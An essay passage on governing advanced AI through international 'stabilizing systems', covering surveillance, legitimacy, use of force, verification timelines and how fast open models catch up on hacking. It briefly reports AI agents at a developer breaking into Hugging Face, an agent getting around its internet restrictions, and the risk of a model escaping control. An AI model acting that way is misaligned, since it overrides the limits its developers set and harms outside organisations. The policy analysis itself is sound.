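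Supporters of a stabilizing system can reply that unrestricted competition may be worse, since it could also concentrate power. If one company pulls far ahead, its executives could gain more power than any elected government, with no constitution or treaty to restrain them.

This reply is strong if one developer is likely to gain a decisive lead, but weaker if several remain close together, because each can then resist the others. A coalition that forbids everyone else from building advanced AI would guarantee a concentration of power in order to prevent one that might not have happened.

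The coalition could reduce this problem by separating enforcement from development. If its members had to obey the same limits as everyone else, and the body running the stabilizing system could not train frontier models, neither the members nor the enforcer would gain a monopoly. This arrangement works only for tasks that modest AI can do, such as checking records.

### The case for strong surveillance

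In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for greatly expanding the power to prevent catastrophes. He compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn only white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

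Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its current "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives differ so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

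If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could easily do so, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. A police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight. Bostrom therefore thinks this kind of danger could require nearly complete surveillance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers review the recordings it flags. This would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world GDP.

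Preventing dangerous AI training doesn't yet require monitoring people's homes, because a government can monitor large data centres instead. But as dangerous training needs less compute, a coalition that won public consent to inspect a few hundred companies might find that the system works only if it monitors ordinary computers.

Bostrom also describes a danger that domestic surveillance can't prevent, which is a technology that rewards the state that attacks first. He thinks the remedy is global governance strong enough to prevent any state from using it. A stabilizing system that could quietly disable foreign data centres might be such a technology. Each state that had one would worry that a rival would use its own first.

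The economist Robin Hanson doubts the broader claim that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he hasn't seen data showing such a trend for bombs, germs, hacking or several other threats, and he worries that policies designed around extreme cases will be bad. AI models have recently succeeded in taking over simulated networks, which is evidence that they are getting better at hacking but doesn't measure actual damage.

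Other critics worry about the harm the remedy could do. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum post whose author admits little confidence in its arguments, opposes worldwide surveillance because it would make totalitarian regimes more likely, including one that nobody could ever remove. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that oppression also creates people who want to destroy civilisation. His main example is from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist whose father was killed by Red Guards invites aliens to invade Earth.

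A novel is weak evidence that harsh surveillance creates more attackers, but the effect could matter for an unreliable system. Suppose 1,000 attackers would succeed without surveillance, and harsh surveillance doubles the number who try. If it stops 99% of them, 20 succeed. If it stops only half, 1,000 still succeed, and everyone has lost their privacy. A coalition with a weak stabilizing system should therefore be especially careful about using harsh methods to compensate for poor detection.

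Bostrom acknowledges most of these dangers. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and says he hasn't settled whether stronger surveillance would be desirable overall. He also considers building the machinery in advance and leaving most of it unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could switch it on. He argues in its favour that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis.

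### An early attempt at international control

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to dispose of them once a system of international control was working. It made the offer to the United Nations in the Baruch Plan, which Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all the dangerous stages of nuclear work, from uranium mines to large reactors, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations.

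The Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. It also expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with states banning and destroying the weapons first and discussing controls later. The Americans didn't trust a ban without inspections. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Negotiations continued without success, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

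In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the debate over nuclear control from 1944 to 1951. They found that radical schemes to control a very dangerous technology can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may endorse international control because it expects the other side to refuse and take the blame.

The order of steps would be just as difficult with AI. If the leading state kept its frontier models while a new authority inspected everyone else, its rivals would suspect it of trying to preserve its lead. If it gave them up first, it would have to trust untested inspections. The two sides could reduce the risk by moving in small stages, such as by each placing one data centre under joint inspection before either closed anything. It is unclear how much the Baruch Plan's failure shows about better-designed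 offers, since Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused to stop on any terms.

States later accepted narrower controls. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities without owning them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, which gives this some support. But those states could still destroy much of the world, so partial control may not be enough even if it is easier to achieve.

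### Four grounds of legitimacy

People may accept a stabilizing system's authority for different reasons. *Legality* means the law permits what the operator does. *Consent* means the people or states affected have agreed to it, directly or through representatives. *Accountability* means someone independent can demand an explanation, correct mistakes and remove the people responsible. *Good results* means the system leaves people safer than they would be without it. An action can satisfy one of these conditions without satisfying the others.

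| Ground | Patching software | Inspecting data centres | Disabling a foreign data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Simple with the owner's permission, otherwise requires legal authority | Requires a licence law or warrant at home and an agreement abroad | Usually illegal without an armed attack or Security Council approval |
| Consent | Each owner can agree or refuse | Governments can agree, but companies and customers may object | Absent unless the state agreed beforehand |
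| Accountability | Owners can examine and reverse changes | Companies can appeal, though secrecy makes this harder | The target may have no court to turn to |
| Good results | Operators can count repaired flaws and failures | Auditors can plant violations and see how many inspectors find | Very hard to confirm |

Patching is the easiest of the three uses to justify, but it is harder to justify when owners don't respond. In 2021, hackers broke into many organisations' Microsoft email servers and left behind programs that let them return. The FBI got a court's permission to delete these programs from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first, but it didn't repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. The operation was legal and narrow, and the FBI announced it and tried to inform the owners afterwards. A stabilizing system that silently rewrote the software of a million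 companies would need much broader authority, and someone would have to pay for any damage.

When a government inspects data centres in its own country, companies can challenge the rules in court and voters can replace the ministers who made them. Inspection by a foreign state depends on the host government's consent. That may satisfy international law, but a dictator's consent is weak evidence that the country's citizens agree. Inspectors also need a legitimate reason for the information they collect, so checking whether a company exceeded a training limit gives them no right to read its customers' messages.

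An attack on a foreign data centre has the weakest claim to legitimacy on every ground. Its supporters would have to rely mainly on good results, which they could hardly ever demonstrate, because no catastrophe would follow whether the attack had prevented one or the AI had been harmless.

### Force against states outside the coalition

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. Countries that joined MIRI's draft treaty would agree in advance that others may act against a dangerous project on their territory, but a country that never joined would not have given that permission.

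The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself against an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American ship that was helping Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that such action required an immediate and overwhelming need that left no time to consider alternatives.

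A training run that might produce a dangerous AI in six months doesn't meet this standard. Force used against a threat that may develop later is called *preventive*, and most international lawyers consider it illegal. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed would help Iraq make weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put much more money and staff into a secret weapons programme, so even the practical benefit is disputed.

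A cyberattack that did no physical damage might not legally count as a use of force, but it could still violate the other state's sovereignty. The coalition might argue that AI is different because waiting until the last moment would make defence impossible. This has some merit if the danger is real and fast-moving. But any state could use the same reasoning against a rival whose technology it feared, and China could apply it to American laboratories as easily as the United States could apply it to Chinese ones.

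The UN Security Council could lawfully bind countries that haven't joined the arrangement. In 2004, it required every UN member to adopt laws against terrorists obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even members that hadn't signed the relevant treaties. It could impose similar duties for dangerous AI. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so it would restrain smaller countries and leave the two leading AI powers free to decide for themselves. Smaller countries would have a better reason to accept an arrangement they had little part in creating if they could vote on its rules.

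### Safeguards that other institutions have tried

**Narrow purpose.** Rules that limit a system to one task work only if people follow them. In the 1990s, UN inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons. American newspapers revealed in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, which seemed to confirm Iraq's long-standing accusations of spying. A technical limit would be harder to abuse. A sealed AI inspector that can output only "compliant" or "violation" can't produce a list of military radio frequencies, even if its operators want one.

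**Shared keys.** Several people or states can each hold part of the key that lets a system act. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, has used this method since 2010 to protect a master key for the internet's naming system. At least three of the seven key holders assigned to a site must take part in each signing ceremony, which the public can watch online. Bostrom similarly suggests a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent parties and shows each official only the information they need.

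Requiring more keyholders to approve an order helps prevent abuse but makes it harder to act in an emergency. Suppose seven states hold keys and decide independently. Each has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive order and a 20% chance of failing to approve a justified one.

| Keys required | Chance that an abusive order succeeds | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.001% |
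| 3 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 79% |

A coalition could require three of its seven keys for an inspection and all seven for disabling a data centre, since a wrongful attack does far more harm than an unnecessary inspection. But the figures are too optimistic if the key holders influence one another. For example, five allies that depend on American protection may all vote as the US government wishes. Bostrom mentions that during the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

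A coalition could publish the rules its system enforces and let outsiders test whether they are sensible. The IAEA already publishes the standard text of its inspection agreements, so states know what inspectors may ask for. The coalition would have to keep some details secret, such as which sites it will check next. Publication also wouldn't show that the operators are running the system as published, so auditors would need signed records from the machines.

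**Independent audit.** From 2006, a secret American court repeatedly approved the collection of almost everyone's phone records. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked documents in 2013. An independent oversight board then examined the programme and found no counterterrorism investigation in which it had made a concrete difference. Auditors can thus reveal a great deal once they have access and permission to publish. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, leaving too few for it to function fully. Auditors of a stabilizing system would therefore need protection from the government that runs it. Each member of a coalition could appoint an auditor whom the other members can't dismiss.

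**Expiry dates.** The law behind the phone-records programme was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it several times and let it lapse only in 2020. The deadlines still forced politicians to debate the law again, and in 2015 Congress used one to end the bulk collection. Engineers could make a deadline harder to ignore by giving the system keys that stop working unless enough members renew them. This would be safe for an inspection system, which can pause for a week, but riskier for one that protects a power grid, because an enemy would know when to attack.

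**Rights of exit.** If a state can leave, its membership still depends on its consent, but it can also use the benefits of membership to prepare for leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by making a departing state give up its large chip clusters first. This protects the other members, but the loss is so large that the right to leave may be mostly theoretical.

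## Could the system be ready before unsafe ones spread?

A coalition could agree on keys, audits and expiry dates and still finish its stabilizing system too late. It needs to build, test and install the system before many people have AI that can do the harm the system is meant to prevent. Its chances of doing so differ for defence, verification and enforcement, because some useful tools already exist while others need new hardware.

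### How long the tools would take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and install dozens of tools for checking compliance with an AI agreement. They thought governments could set up a register of AI chips in under a year and limit communication between groups of chips in one to two years. Fitting existing chips with a security processor and a sealed case would take one to three years. New chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five years, including the time to replace enough of the old ones. Their estimate for a data centre that both sides trust was wide, at one to six years, because nobody knows how hard it would be to rule out hidden weaknesses in its hardware.

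These figures assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart called their assumptions very optimistic and had low confidence in most of the estimates. The count of years also starts only when work begins. Of the methods Baker and colleagues studied, only those that rely on people, such as interviews, are nearly ready now.

| Task | First useful version | Stronger version |
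|---|---|---|
| Defending infrastructure | Already in use, with frontier models that find and repair flaws | End of 2027 for ARIA's proof-writing tools, then years to replace old equipment |
| Verifying agreements | Under a year for interviews, whistleblower programmes and counting chips | 2–5 years for secure chips, 1–6 for a trusted data centre |
| Enforcing limits | Under a year for a chip register and satellite searches | 1–3 years for licences that existing chips must renew, 2–4 for chips that report their location |

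Starting early matters most for hardware. Suppose engineers need two years to develop a sealed security processor and another year to mass-produce and install it. If they start when states sign a treaty in January 2028, they finish in January 2031. If they have already developed the processor when the treaty is signed, they finish in January 2029. A government can therefore save two years by paying for development before it knows whether there will be a treaty.

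### How quickly others catch up

How soon unsafe systems could spread is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can test them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on an index that combines many tests. The gap could also reasonably be described as longer. Eight points is about seven months of progress at the frontier's average rate since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. It is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

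In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated company network described earlier, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

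The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), is six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find security flaws. Z.ai's own results were more favorable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of exploiting them. A developer can train for a particular test, so the independent estimate is better evidence. But an attacker who needs only the skill that Z.ai trained may not have to wait six months.

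AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the difference between July's estimate (four to seven months) and October's (six or seven months) doesn't show that the gap is widening. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April.

Once a capability has spread, it also gets cheaper. The compute needed to train it falls roughly threefold a year, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year. Together these trends cut the cost by a factor of 3.9 a year, so training that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.7 million in three years. Running the models is cheap too. One full attempt at AISI's company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

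### Nine doublings are not a capability gap

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by *task length*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Between 2019 and 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. Recent estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and AISI are close to four months. For hacking alone, The Decoder reports that the group Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months. The table shows what each rate would mean during a three-year project that began when models could do one-hour tasks.

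| Time per doubling | Doublings in three years | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 | 512 hours |
| 5.7 months | About 6.3 | About 80 hours |
| 7 months | About 5.1 | About 35 hours |

Opponents that can complete tasks 512 times as long wouldn't necessarily be 512 times as capable. Task length is only one scale, and on Epoch AI's index the same three years of progress would be a steady rise of about 42 points. Most of METR's tasks also involve software, and a model that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily better at hiding chips or deceiving an inspector. A proof checker can reject a false proof even if the model that wrote it can complete much longer tasks.

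The doublings measure the frontier's progress, but the capability gap also depends on how much the coalition's system improves over the same period. Suppose engineers choose a model at the start and build around it for three years. At one doubling every four months, the model will be nine doublings behind the frontier when the system enters service. If they can replace it with a current model a year before the end, the new model will be only three behind. Replacing the model is fairly easy when the system's safety depends on a proof checker, because the checker works the same way whichever model found the proof. When safety depends on tests, the engineers have to repeat them for each new model.

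Even a one-year-old model would be further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models are. A criminal could then download a better hacking model than the one protecting the power grid. To avoid this, a coalition would have to update its defensive system at least twice a year, borrow a frontier model, or use the weaker system only for jobs where the gap matters little.

### The adaptation buffer

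The first developers to reach a dangerous capability have some time to prepare before everyone else has it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an *adaptation buffer*, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. For example, Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview.

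Toner offers the buffer as an alternative to keeping dangerous AI away from attackers forever. She compares that goal to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should also reduce the harm from capabilities that do spread.

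Many of the measures Toner suggests need no advanced AI. Governments could train the staff of water and power companies, plan how to recover from a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. A stabilizing system could help with some of this, but a government that used the whole buffer to build one might have been better off taking these measures instead.

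Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, or researchers can predict the capability earlier. If researchers predict a capability three months before the first developer reaches it, and an open model reaches it six months after that developer, defenders have nine months to prepare.

### How long is the buffer now?

The October estimate suggests a buffer of six to seven months for hacking. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an open model might match its hacking ability in March or April 2027. This agrees with Haigh's expectation that such models will appear during 2027. The buffer is long enough to repair many flaws in widely used software, but far too short to replace a power company's old control equipment. None of the hardware in Scher and Thiergart's estimates would be ready in that time either.

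Defenders can't use all of this time. Suppose they need one month to get access to the new model, two to find and fix the flaws, and four to install the fixes everywhere. That takes seven months, so the last operators would still be unprotected when attackers got an equivalent model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open releases who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

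Repairing software can also help attackers, because the repair shows them where the flaw was. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive it in an update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. So if a stabilizing system repairs thousands of flaws, its operators have to get each repair to users quickly.

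Attackers can also shorten the buffer by spending more. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, five times as much text to work with per task, its hacking task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals ten months of progress. If open models improve as much with extra text, a well-funded attacker could more than make up for a six-month lag, at least against defenders who didn't increase their own budgets.

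According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai added a short delay by letting vetted security partners test the model for two weeks before publishing its parameters. Open release also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke in, and an organisation without access to the best closed models could do the same.

That incident also shows that a buffer protects only against people who get the technology later. The break-in came from agents at a leading developer, though the developer did not intend to attack anyone. If the first model with a new ability escapes its developer's control, there is no buffer for that ability. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to it.

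### When AI can do the research

Unsafe systems would spread sooner if AI systems took over AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Both companies have an interest in seeming close to such a result, but they also have the best view of their own progress.

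Others expect much slower change. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that its median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI research could be automated long before AGI arrives. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

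If OpenAI meets its target, a coalition starting at the end of 2026 would have about 15 months. It could register chips, count them, interview staff and perhaps limit communication between groups of chips, but it would not have new secure chips or ARIA's successors in wide use. With ten years, it could probably finish everything in the table. A coalition doesn't know which forecast is right, so it makes sense to install the quick tools and start work on the slow ones now.

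### Would AI speed up the safety work as well?

The same AI could help build the stabilizing system. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, AI agents did better than human researchers at improving the training of a small model. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

But only part of the work is research. Suppose a three-year project consists of two years of research and one year of manufacturing and installation. If AI makes the research four times faster, the project takes 18 months, and even if the research took no time, the manufacturing and installation would still take a year. Scher and Thiergart say research takes up most of the time needed for most of their tools, so AI could help a great deal, but it would help less with plans that require replacing millions of chips.

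Better training methods don't face this delay, because a developer can use them in the next training run. AI that speeds up all research equally would therefore tend to advance frontier AI more than a stabilizing system made of hardware, inspectors and treaties. A system made mostly of software, such as ARIA's proof tools, would be at less of a disadvantage. Governments could also direct more AI labour towards safety, but companies own most of it and have other uses for it.

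### Pauses by the leading companies

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, and then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These decisions show that a leading company can stop when its own systems alarm it. But by December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay probably lasted only weeks or months.

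A pause by the leader can shorten the buffer. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability in March and an open-weight developer would reach it independently in September. If the leader pauses for two months, it reaches the capability in May, and defenders have four months with its model before the open one appears, instead of six. Axios reports that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases.

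The result is different if the follower learns from the leader, for example by *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, though they had not proved it. If followers do depend on copying, the leader's two-month pause would also delay them by about two months, and defenders would keep the full six months.

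A developer can preserve the buffer by restricting access to a model, as with Mythos Preview, instead of pausing. But the dangerous model then exists sooner than it would with a pause, and someone may lose control of it or steal it.

### Chips and stolen models

Chip controls can lengthen the buffer by making it harder for followers to train large models. Toner thinks they are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit how many countries or companies can train frontier models. They therefore help mainly before an open model appears. Estimates of the lag don't clearly show that existing controls have lengthened it, although it might have been shorter without them.

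If someone steals the parameters of a frontier model, the buffer ends at once. Scher and Thiergart cite an assessment that securing parameters against the most capable states could take many years. They recommend keeping each model in a few data centres, since this may also be the only chance to monitor how people use it. A coalition that relied on a six-month buffer would therefore depend on the security of every leading laboratory.

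### Starting with part of the system

A coalition could avoid some of the delay by installing an incomplete system first. Suppose ten violations of an agreement occur each year. A full system will be ready after three years and detect 90% of them, while a simple one will be ready after one year and detect 40%. If the coalition waits for the full system, it will detect 18 of the 50 violations in the first five years. If it starts with the simple one and replaces it when the full system is ready, it will detect 26.

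An early version could use registers, cameras, inspections and interviews, with secure chips added later. Inspectors with physical access could make up for some of the missing technology by updating the software of existing chips so that they need regular permission to operate, then using cameras to make sure nobody tampers with them. Scher and Thiergart think this could be possible in one to three years, although the software alone would almost certainly not stop a state.

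Deploying a weak system early also has risks. Opponents can study it and learn to evade it, and governments may relax because they think they are protected. If the system wrongly disconnected a hospital, the public could turn against even a better version. The coalition can limit these risks by starting with actions that are easy to reverse and by publishing what the system cannot detect. It should still begin soon. Scher and Thiergart warn that verification tools that withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult to build, and with each year of delay, inspectors will face stronger opponents when they first use the system.
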